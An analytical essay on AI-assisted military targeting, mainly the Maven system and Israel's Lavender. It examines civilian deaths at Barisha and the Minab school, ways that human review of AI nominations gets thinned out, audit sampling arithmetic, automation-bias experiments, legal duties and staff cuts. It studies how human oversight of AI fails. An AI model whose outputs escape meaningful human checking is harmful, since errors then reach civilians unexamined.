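The before-and-after comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused the increase. To test that, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version The Intercept published, Shabibi (2026) makes the more modest claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they don't rule out that harm would have been even greater without Maven.

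The first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent, according to Manson's book as Bot Mutiny relays it. With accuracy that low, reviewers would have had to examine each detection closely, but there is no public record of how long they spent. The figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers first trained the models on drone video from there. The best-documented reduction in checking in Somalia is the change in the rules.

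The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed by an airstrike near El Buur in April 2018. The Intercept later published the Pentagon's investigation of a 2018 strike that killed a woman and her daughter, Luul and Mariam, after they had stayed in El Buur. The investigation found that the participants had followed standard procedures. It is unknown whether Maven played any part in the strike, but the finding shows that a review can meet every requirement and still miss the passengers in a truck.

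### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in northwestern Syria. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

A man named Barakat was in the vehicle with two friends, about 300 metres from the compound. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they had finished a day's work at an olive press and were driving home with coffee and pumpkin seeds when helicopters fired on them. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died.

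The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not reveal who was in it or where it was going. A commander whose troops are mid-raid may reasonably fear that an approaching car carries fighters, and may have only seconds to decide. Nothing public shows how long anyone watched the car or whether they looked for evidence that it was harmless. A vehicle that people missed is also harder to check than most, because nobody was watching it before the software found it.

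The Pentagon has acknowledged civilian harm in at least one later operation that used Maven. After US strikes in Iraq in 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged this for individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. In its admission, the Pentagon did not explain whether the software, the reviewers or the weapon was at fault.

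### Review times in Iran

No one has published a measurement of how long people spent reviewing each target in the first weeks of the Iran war. Steven Feldstein's remark that operators had very little time is an outside expert's judgment. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, by the commentator benvanroo, dates the rate of 80 targets an hour with Maven to 2024, so that rate does not measure how long officers took in Iran.

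A short look on the morning of the strike may be enough for a target that analysts prepared before the war, if someone examined it thoroughly the week before. It is a serious problem if the last thorough check was years earlier, as seems to have happened at Minab.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the number of children at 123 or more and notes that reported totals range from 150 to 175.

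Outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data reportedly supplied the coordinates and evidently still treated the site as military. The data's exact age is not public. If an analyst raised concerns in 2019, as Senator Tim Kaine wrote, the record had been in doubt for at least six years, far longer than the 90-day age limit for imagery used in damage estimates.

The fullest account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to Erfan's summary, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts at the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI for work that had once taken analysts hours. Erfan's headline is misleading because it mentions only AI, while his article lists all four causes.

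*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, identifies the AI system as Maven. Early coverage had instead discussed whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude chose the school. An essay republished by the Dutch group Palestina Komitee argues that this question was a distraction, because the targeting ran on Maven.

None of these accounts explains exactly what Maven did with the school. It might have proposed the site, moved an existing target up a list, or displayed a record that people had approved years before. If Maven proposed the site, the error began in the software, but if it displayed an old record, it only passed the error on, although a smooth display may have made the record look more reliable than it was. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer describes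 the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But if the coordinates came from an old database, the mistake happened before anyone launched a missile.

*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That is compatible with the Bloomberg account if officials relied on the software for a check it could not perform.

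The Pentagon has said little. According to Erfan, President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike early in the investigation. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. PressTV is an outlet of the Iranian state, a party to the war, but it attributes the claim to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

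The inquiry has moved slowly:

- In March 2026, the military began an independent investigation and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.
- On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
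- On July 16, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said that the investigation had sat with a military command for months, while leaders held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.
- By November 26, the findings were still unpublished.

The missing intelligence review matters because it would show how the record got through each check. Interviews with the people who carried out the strike can establish what they saw that day, but those people may never have met the analysts who validated the site years earlier.

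### What a check would have cost at Minab

Two simple checks would probably have exposed the error. A reviewer could have compared a recent image with the one in the file and searched public sources for the building's name and use, as journalists later did. Someone could also have answered the analyst's objection, if it was on file.

The comparison and search might take one to two analyst-hours, and following up the objection perhaps another hour, plus a wait for the reply. A school that had been there for years would have appeared in records or images from almost any recent month, so no drone had to watch the building.

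Nobody knew beforehand which target was wrong, so the command would have had to run this check on every target. At one to three hours each, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 to 3,000 analyst-hours. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could finish in about six to 19 working days, and the months of planning before the war left enough time for this. The number of strikes on February 28 therefore doesn't explain why no one checked this site properly beforehand, although the staff cuts might.

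### What reduced review still catches

Reviewers who can't check everything tend to do part of the check. The reported cases include five forms of reduced review, and the evidence for them ranges from published doctrine to disputed testimony.

| Form of review | Reported example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | Confirming that a target is male (Gaza; testimony, which the IDF disputes) | Women whom the software marked by mistake | Men whom it marked by mistake |
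| Complete file | Working through a checklist (Gaza; testimony); revalidating the Minab site (press reports) | Missing coordinates or estimates | A complete file on the wrong place |
| Batch approval | One casualty limit for all junior militants (Gaza; testimony, which the IDF disputes) | A category that is unlawful as a whole | Individuals who differ from the rest |
| Exceptions only | Vetting only risky targets (US doctrine); fuller checks for senior commanders (Gaza; testimony) | Errors in the selected cases | Errors in cases that seemed routine |
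| Earlier sample | Relying on Lavender's 90 percent (Gaza; testimony) | A system that is wrong most of the time | Any particular error, and later changes |

A 20-second check of one attribute is useful only if that attribute often reveals errors. Suppose that 100 names include ten mistakes and that two of those ten are women. Rejecting the women leaves eight mistakes among 98 names, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8. If most mistakes come from phones that have changed hands, a different check might catch more of them. Officers could compare a recent recording from the phone with an older one of the militant, if they have one. That would take longer than recognizing a male voice, but it would test for the error that B. considered most common.

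Checking that a file is complete is useful when files often lack something essential, but dangerous when people treat it as confirmation that the contents are correct. Officials may have revalidated the Minab site several times, and each approval would have made the next reviewer more confident, even if no reviewer had looked at the building.

Batch approval saves the most time on the hardest decisions. The officers in Gaza said that in the first weeks the army set a limit of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so that nobody had to weigh each strike separately. The limit later fell to five and then rose again, according to B. An American general quoted in Transcend's text said that in the campaign against Islamic State, the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of CENTCOM for a strike expected to kill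 15. A fixed limit can stop the worst strikes, but it doesn't distinguish between a militant who fires rockets every night and one who has never fired a weapon.

A single person can also create a very large batch. One officer told Abraham that he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision to have made without higher approval. Checking each name for five minutes would have taken him 100 hours, and he might have found that some did not belong there.

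Reviewing only exceptions makes sense when analysts are scarce, as long as the rule selects the cases most likely to be wrong. American vetting doctrine is meant to do this. The officers in Gaza described a different rule, under which senior commanders received careful checks and junior militants did not. That rule directs labor to the targets with the highest military value, but a junior member whom nobody had tracked before the war is probably easier to confuse with a civilian than a well-known commander.

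An earlier sample lets a command approve thousands of names after checking only a few hundred, but it reflects the system's accuracy only at the time staff drew it. Suppose that 20,000 names are 90 percent correct, and the army then lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 more, of which only 60 percent are correct (both figures are invented). The number of mistakes rises from 2,000 to 6,000. Unless someone draws a new sample, officers will still believe that the list is 90 percent accurate.

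## Dividing limited review time and testing whether errors are caught

Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations in a day and has 300 analysts, about as many as worked in Israel's target center early in the Gaza war. At eight productive hours each, they have 2,400 hours. They could give every nomination a 2.4-hour desk check, or give 47 nominations a full check of 50.4 hours each and leave the other 953 unchecked. The commander has to choose how to divide the hours, and then needs a way to test whether the checks catch errors.

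### Ways to divide the hours

One option is to cap nominations at the number analysts can check fully, as with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 limit of about 20 candidate targets per vetting session. In Gaza, by contrast, the army lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets, according to an officer. A cap leaves many real targets unexamined, and if the software decides which nominations fit under it, analysts may receive those with the highest confidence scores rather than the most important ones.

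A commander can also let the software nominate freely but forbid strikes on anything unchecked. The Joint Chiefs' 2009 rule similarly requires an analyst who lacks positive identification to stop. The weak point is the definition of "checked", because a commander with 953 nominations waiting could release them all by deciding that a 20-second look at each is enough.

Another approach is to rank nominations by risk and fully check the riskiest, as American vetting doctrine recommends. *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022) proposes automating the ranking with a controller that uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of yes or no. The controller combines the AI's confidence at each stage of targeting with the commander's current tolerance for risk. It then determines which stages the AI may speed up and which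 need human verification. Only humans can do the final verification and authorize fire.

Focusing review on nominations with low confidence scores can miss errors that the software scores highly. A school that an old database lists as a military site might get a high confidence score because nothing in the data contradicts the listing. The commander may also accept more risk when nominations pile up, which would reduce checking when reviewers are most rushed.

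Checking every nomination lightly means a human sees each one, but it misses errors that only a closer check would reveal. Officer B.'s account of 20-second reviews is the extreme case, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) doubt it in *What is Human in Judgment?*. Citing The Washington Post, they write that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

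The least labor-intensive choice is to audit a random sample of nominations and strike the rest based on the result, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender. The audit corrects only the errors in the sample.

The comparison of these rules uses invented rates. In it, 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, a full check catches 90 percent of errors, a desk check catches 50 percent, and neither rejects a correct nomination. Errors are three times as common among the 47 riskiest nominations as in the whole list.

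| Rule | Checks per day | Wrong nominations struck | Correct targets left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the intake, or hold back whatever is unchecked | 47 full | Fewer than 1 | 858 |
| Check the 47 riskiest fully, strike the rest | 47 full | 87 | 0 |
| Check all at a desk | 1,000 desk | 50 | 0 |
| Audit a random sample, strike the rest | 47 full | 96 | 0 |

Ranking does badly here because the staff can complete few full checks. Even if the ranking were perfect and all 47 nominations they checked were wrong, 58 errors would get through, more than with desk checks. But desk checks miss some kinds of error. If most of the errors involved families who had moved in the week before, desk checks might catch only one in ten, and 90 wrong nominations would get through.

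A commander can also combine the rules. Suppose 600 of the nominations are radars and other easily recognized military equipment. Half an hour on each of those, a desk check on 380 others and a full check on the 20 most doubtful would take 2,220 hours, which the 300 analysts could manage. Holding back any nomination that remained in doubt would add no labor, though it would exclude some real targets.

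None of these rules covers what happens after a strike goes badly wrong. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to temporarily suspend the AI system in comparable missions whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and the approval process, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new versions once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit.

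An advantage of the stop rule is that a commander can't satisfy it with paperwork. However, it works only after people have died and someone has found out, and a command that would lose its main targeting system during a war has a strong reason to dispute the evidence. The strike on the school in Minab came on the first day of a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets, so a suspension would have greatly hampered the military. A command could also suspend a system when sampling finds too many errors, without waiting for a disaster.

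### What a sample can establish

If a share *p* of nominations is wrong and analysts check *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, the sample needs 29 cases if 10 percent of nominations are wrong and 299 if 1 percent are. The rarer the errors, the more labor it takes to find even one:

| Share of nominations that are wrong | Cases needed | Analyst-hours, desk checks | Analyst-hours, full checks |
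|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 70 | 1,462 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 142 | 2,974 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 718 | 15,070 |

A full audit able to detect a 1 percent error rate would occupy all 300 analysts for more than six days. The formula assumes that the analysts recognize every error they see. If they recognize only half, they need to check about twice as many cases, 59 instead of 29 and 598 instead of 299.

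A sample with no errors sets only a rough upper limit on the error rate. If analysts check 29 nominations and find no errors, they have good evidence that the error rate is below 10 percent. But a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time would still have no errors in 23 percent of samples that size.

Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample than finding one error. If the Israeli sample that put Lavender's accuracy at about 90 percent contained 300 names, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. On a list of 37,000 names, that would mean between about 2,400 and 5,000 mistakes, even if the sample was random and the staff judged every name correctly.

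An average can also hide large differences in accuracy between kinds of target. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 nominations are military equipment, of which 1 percent are wrong, and 100 are houses, of which 40 percent are wrong. The whole list has 49 errors, so auditors would correctly report that the system is about 95 percent accurate. A reviewer who applied that figure to a house would badly overestimate the chance that the nomination was correct. Auditing a separate sample of 29 houses would almost certainly reveal the problem, because so many of them are wrong.

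Even an accurate error rate for houses gives the reviewer only starting odds for a particular house, because the audit sample contains no evidence about whether that house holds weapons or a family. A command can use an audit to decide whether to keep using a system or how much checking its nominations need, but someone still has to examine the evidence about each house before deciding whether to strike it.

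### Experiments on following wrong advice

Audits measure the software's errors, but reviewers make errors too. They may rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the airplane hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each image. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether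 the recommendation was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time when they had the chance. With AI advice, the chance of switching was 19 percent for those least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those moderately familiar, and 22 percent for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers more likely to defer to software than no course would.

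However, switching may be a sensible response to advice, because participants did little better than chance in the practice rounds. They got an average of 2.65 out of five right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

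The cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between the groups, but they did not test this. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice airplanes correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

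The experiment is much better evidence about wrongly accepting AI advice than about wrongly rejecting it. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. But the number of trials analyzed nearly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and kept that answer.

These results are encouraging for militaries, but they apply only partly to targeting. The participants had a guide to the airplane's features, but reviewers can't use a guide to determine whether a house is a weapons store. The participants also committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation, whereas reviewers of a nomination usually see the software's label first. A command could copy the experiment's order with almost no extra work by giving reviewers the video and phone records before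 the software's conclusion. This might prevent some errors, although reviewers would still know that the house had been flagged.

The experiments also can't show how much rushing reduces accuracy, because every participant worked under a time limit and more of the airplane was hidden in the rounds with less time. A useful follow-up would give experienced officers the same nominations with either 20 seconds or 20 minutes for review and count the wrong ones they approve.

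### Experiments on rare errors

As the software improves, reviewers see fewer errors, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed it 7 percent of the time when it appeared in 50 percent of the images, but 30 percent of the time when it appeared in 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

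People reviewing machine nominations are looking for a rare item, the mistake. If 500 of 1,000 nominations were wrong and reviewers missed 7 percent of the errors, 35 would get through. If only ten were wrong and reviewers missed 30 percent, three would get through. More accurate software therefore still lets fewer errors through overall, but reviewers catch a smaller share of them than their record on frequent errors would suggest.

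The misses have at least two likely causes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people can develop a habit of quickly responding that nothing is there. A reviewer who has approved 200 nominations in a row may develop the same habit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to wandering attention.

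Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare objects, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding occasional bursts of trials in which the object appeared often and people received feedback, and this also increased false alarms. Requiring two approvals or a minimum time on each file may therefore do less than a command expects.

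The comparison with targeting is closest when an analyst scans video for a child or looks through dozens of similar files an hour. It is weaker when an analyst spends three hours tracing where a report came from, because that work is not a visual search and a reflexive answer is less likely. The 30 percent figure does not apply directly to either task.

### Signs that reviewers really checked

An outsider checking whether reviews were thorough can look at the records they leave, of which the rejection rate is the easiest to obtain. If an audit finds that 10 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject almost none, the review is clearly failing. But a rejection rate of 10 percent doesn't prove that the review works, because reviewers who rejected 100 of 1,000 nominations at random would stop only about ten of the 100 wrong ones, along with about 90 correct ones. An auditor therefore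 needs to recheck some of both the rejected and the approved nominations.

Time per item is useful mainly for ruling out a thorough check, since nobody can trace a source in 20 seconds. A long review time is weaker evidence that the check was thorough, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. Averages are especially misleading. A mean of ten minutes could come from nine nominations that took one minute each and a tenth that took 91, so the log should record the time for each review.

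Requests for new collection suggest that a reviewer noticed a gap in the evidence. A command that never requests any is probably relying on the evidence the software already had, unless its targets are all easy to recognize or it has no free cameras. But reviewers can request a drone as a routine step and approve the strike before it arrives. A more informative measure is how many requests produced new evidence before the decision, and how often that evidence changed the decision.

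The most direct test is to plant false nominations and see whether reviewers catch them. For example, an exercise team could insert a file on a clinic that an old record lists as a warehouse. If reviewers caught all 29 planted errors, that would be good evidence, by the sampling formula, that they miss fewer than 10 percent of errors of that kind. If they caught 18 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

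Planted cases that are too easy can make review look more reliable than it is. Reviewers who notice coordinates in the middle of a lake may still miss a clinic, and those who learn what planted files look like will catch them and still miss real errors. Planted cases also may not make reviewers more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved. In live operations, a command would need an absolute block to keep a planted file from ever reaching a weapon.

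### Whether scarce analysts lower the legal duty

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps defines feasible precautions as "practicable or practically possible" given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Many governments apply the same definition beyond those weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether a shortage of analysts is one of those circumstances.

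The case for counting the labor of checking a target begins with the word "feasible." An officer with ten minutes can't observe a target for a day, and it would be unfair to judge the officer as if that had been possible. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists the time, resources or money a precaution requires among the factors that affect whether it is feasible. A poorer army would also be unable to fight lawfully if the law demanded the staff and drones of a rich one. Retired general David Deptula adds the practical argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful in a war with a country like China, given the pace and scale of such a war.

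Those on the other side can cite Human Rights Watch's point that a force can't use a lack of time as an excuse if it created the shortage itself. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor called the duty to verify targets high but not absolute, and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on potential targets. On this reading, the duty begins well before an officer opens a file, and it extends to commanders who decide how many analysts to employ and how many targets to demand.

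The two sides may disagree less about the officer than about the commander. Both can accept that the officer should do the best possible check in ten minutes. But Article 57 covers "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it seems reasonable also to ask whether whoever set the rate could have set a lower one. For a planned strike, waiting is nearly always possible. Waiting may sacrifice a military advantage, which the definition allows a commander to consider, but the presumption of civilian status still applies if doubt remains.

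The strength of the excuse therefore depends on how the shortage arose. It is strongest when an enemy attack suddenly produces hundreds of urgent targets, and much weaker for a first-day strike after months of planning. It is weakest when a government has dismissed the people whose job was to prevent such errors, because the government chose the shortage and could have reversed it.

### Cuts to American civilian-harm staff

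In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce civilian harm. The plan included dedicated staff at its commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, data and research. By February 2025, seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). That month, officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the program. By the end of September, none was fully complete.

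Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders in early 2025 how far to cut. None of them chose to eliminate the program. CENTCOM asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Its request had no effect:

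| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| CENTCOM | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center | About 40 | 9 |

The figures for the center come from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center still had nine people in July 2026 and that they were not allowed to investigate the Minab strike.

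There were never enough of these specialists to check every target, but they could have run audits. CENTCOM's 16 could have done about 53 desk checks in an eight-hour day, while American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. CENTCOM said it needed at least nine people to function. That many could have finished a desk audit of 29 nominations in one working day, while the one person who remained would need almost nine days. The cuts made it less likely that an independent reviewer would find the error at Minab, but no one has shown that they caused it.

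The program also trained people to challenge a target's identification. The Army restarted a school for red teams, groups that independently test a plan's assumptions, and held its first course in 2023. CENTCOM brought red-team analysts into its targeting for one operation. The Army has since stopped funding the instructors and a database of civilian harm that was due to start operating in October 2025. Without such a database, a command would find it harder to compare its estimates with the results of strikes.

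In an XVIII Airborne Corps exercise, the center's AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent. The Department of War does not give the actual times or the number of errors. The saving is believable for finding and comparing records, and could free analysts for harder questions. The center has also added a layer of civilian data to Maven. This should make schools and clinics easier to see during planning, but it is an independent check on a Maven nomination only if the data and the nomination rely on different records.

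The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon may be failing to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, which was part of an effort the country had co-founded.

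A House committee's defense bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to target selection and mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the civilian-harm program with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and letting every regional command rebuild its team. According to Defense One, Colby wrote in his memo that this would be enough for investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. All three happen after a strike, so the commands would still have to decide whether the new staff may examine nominations beforehand.
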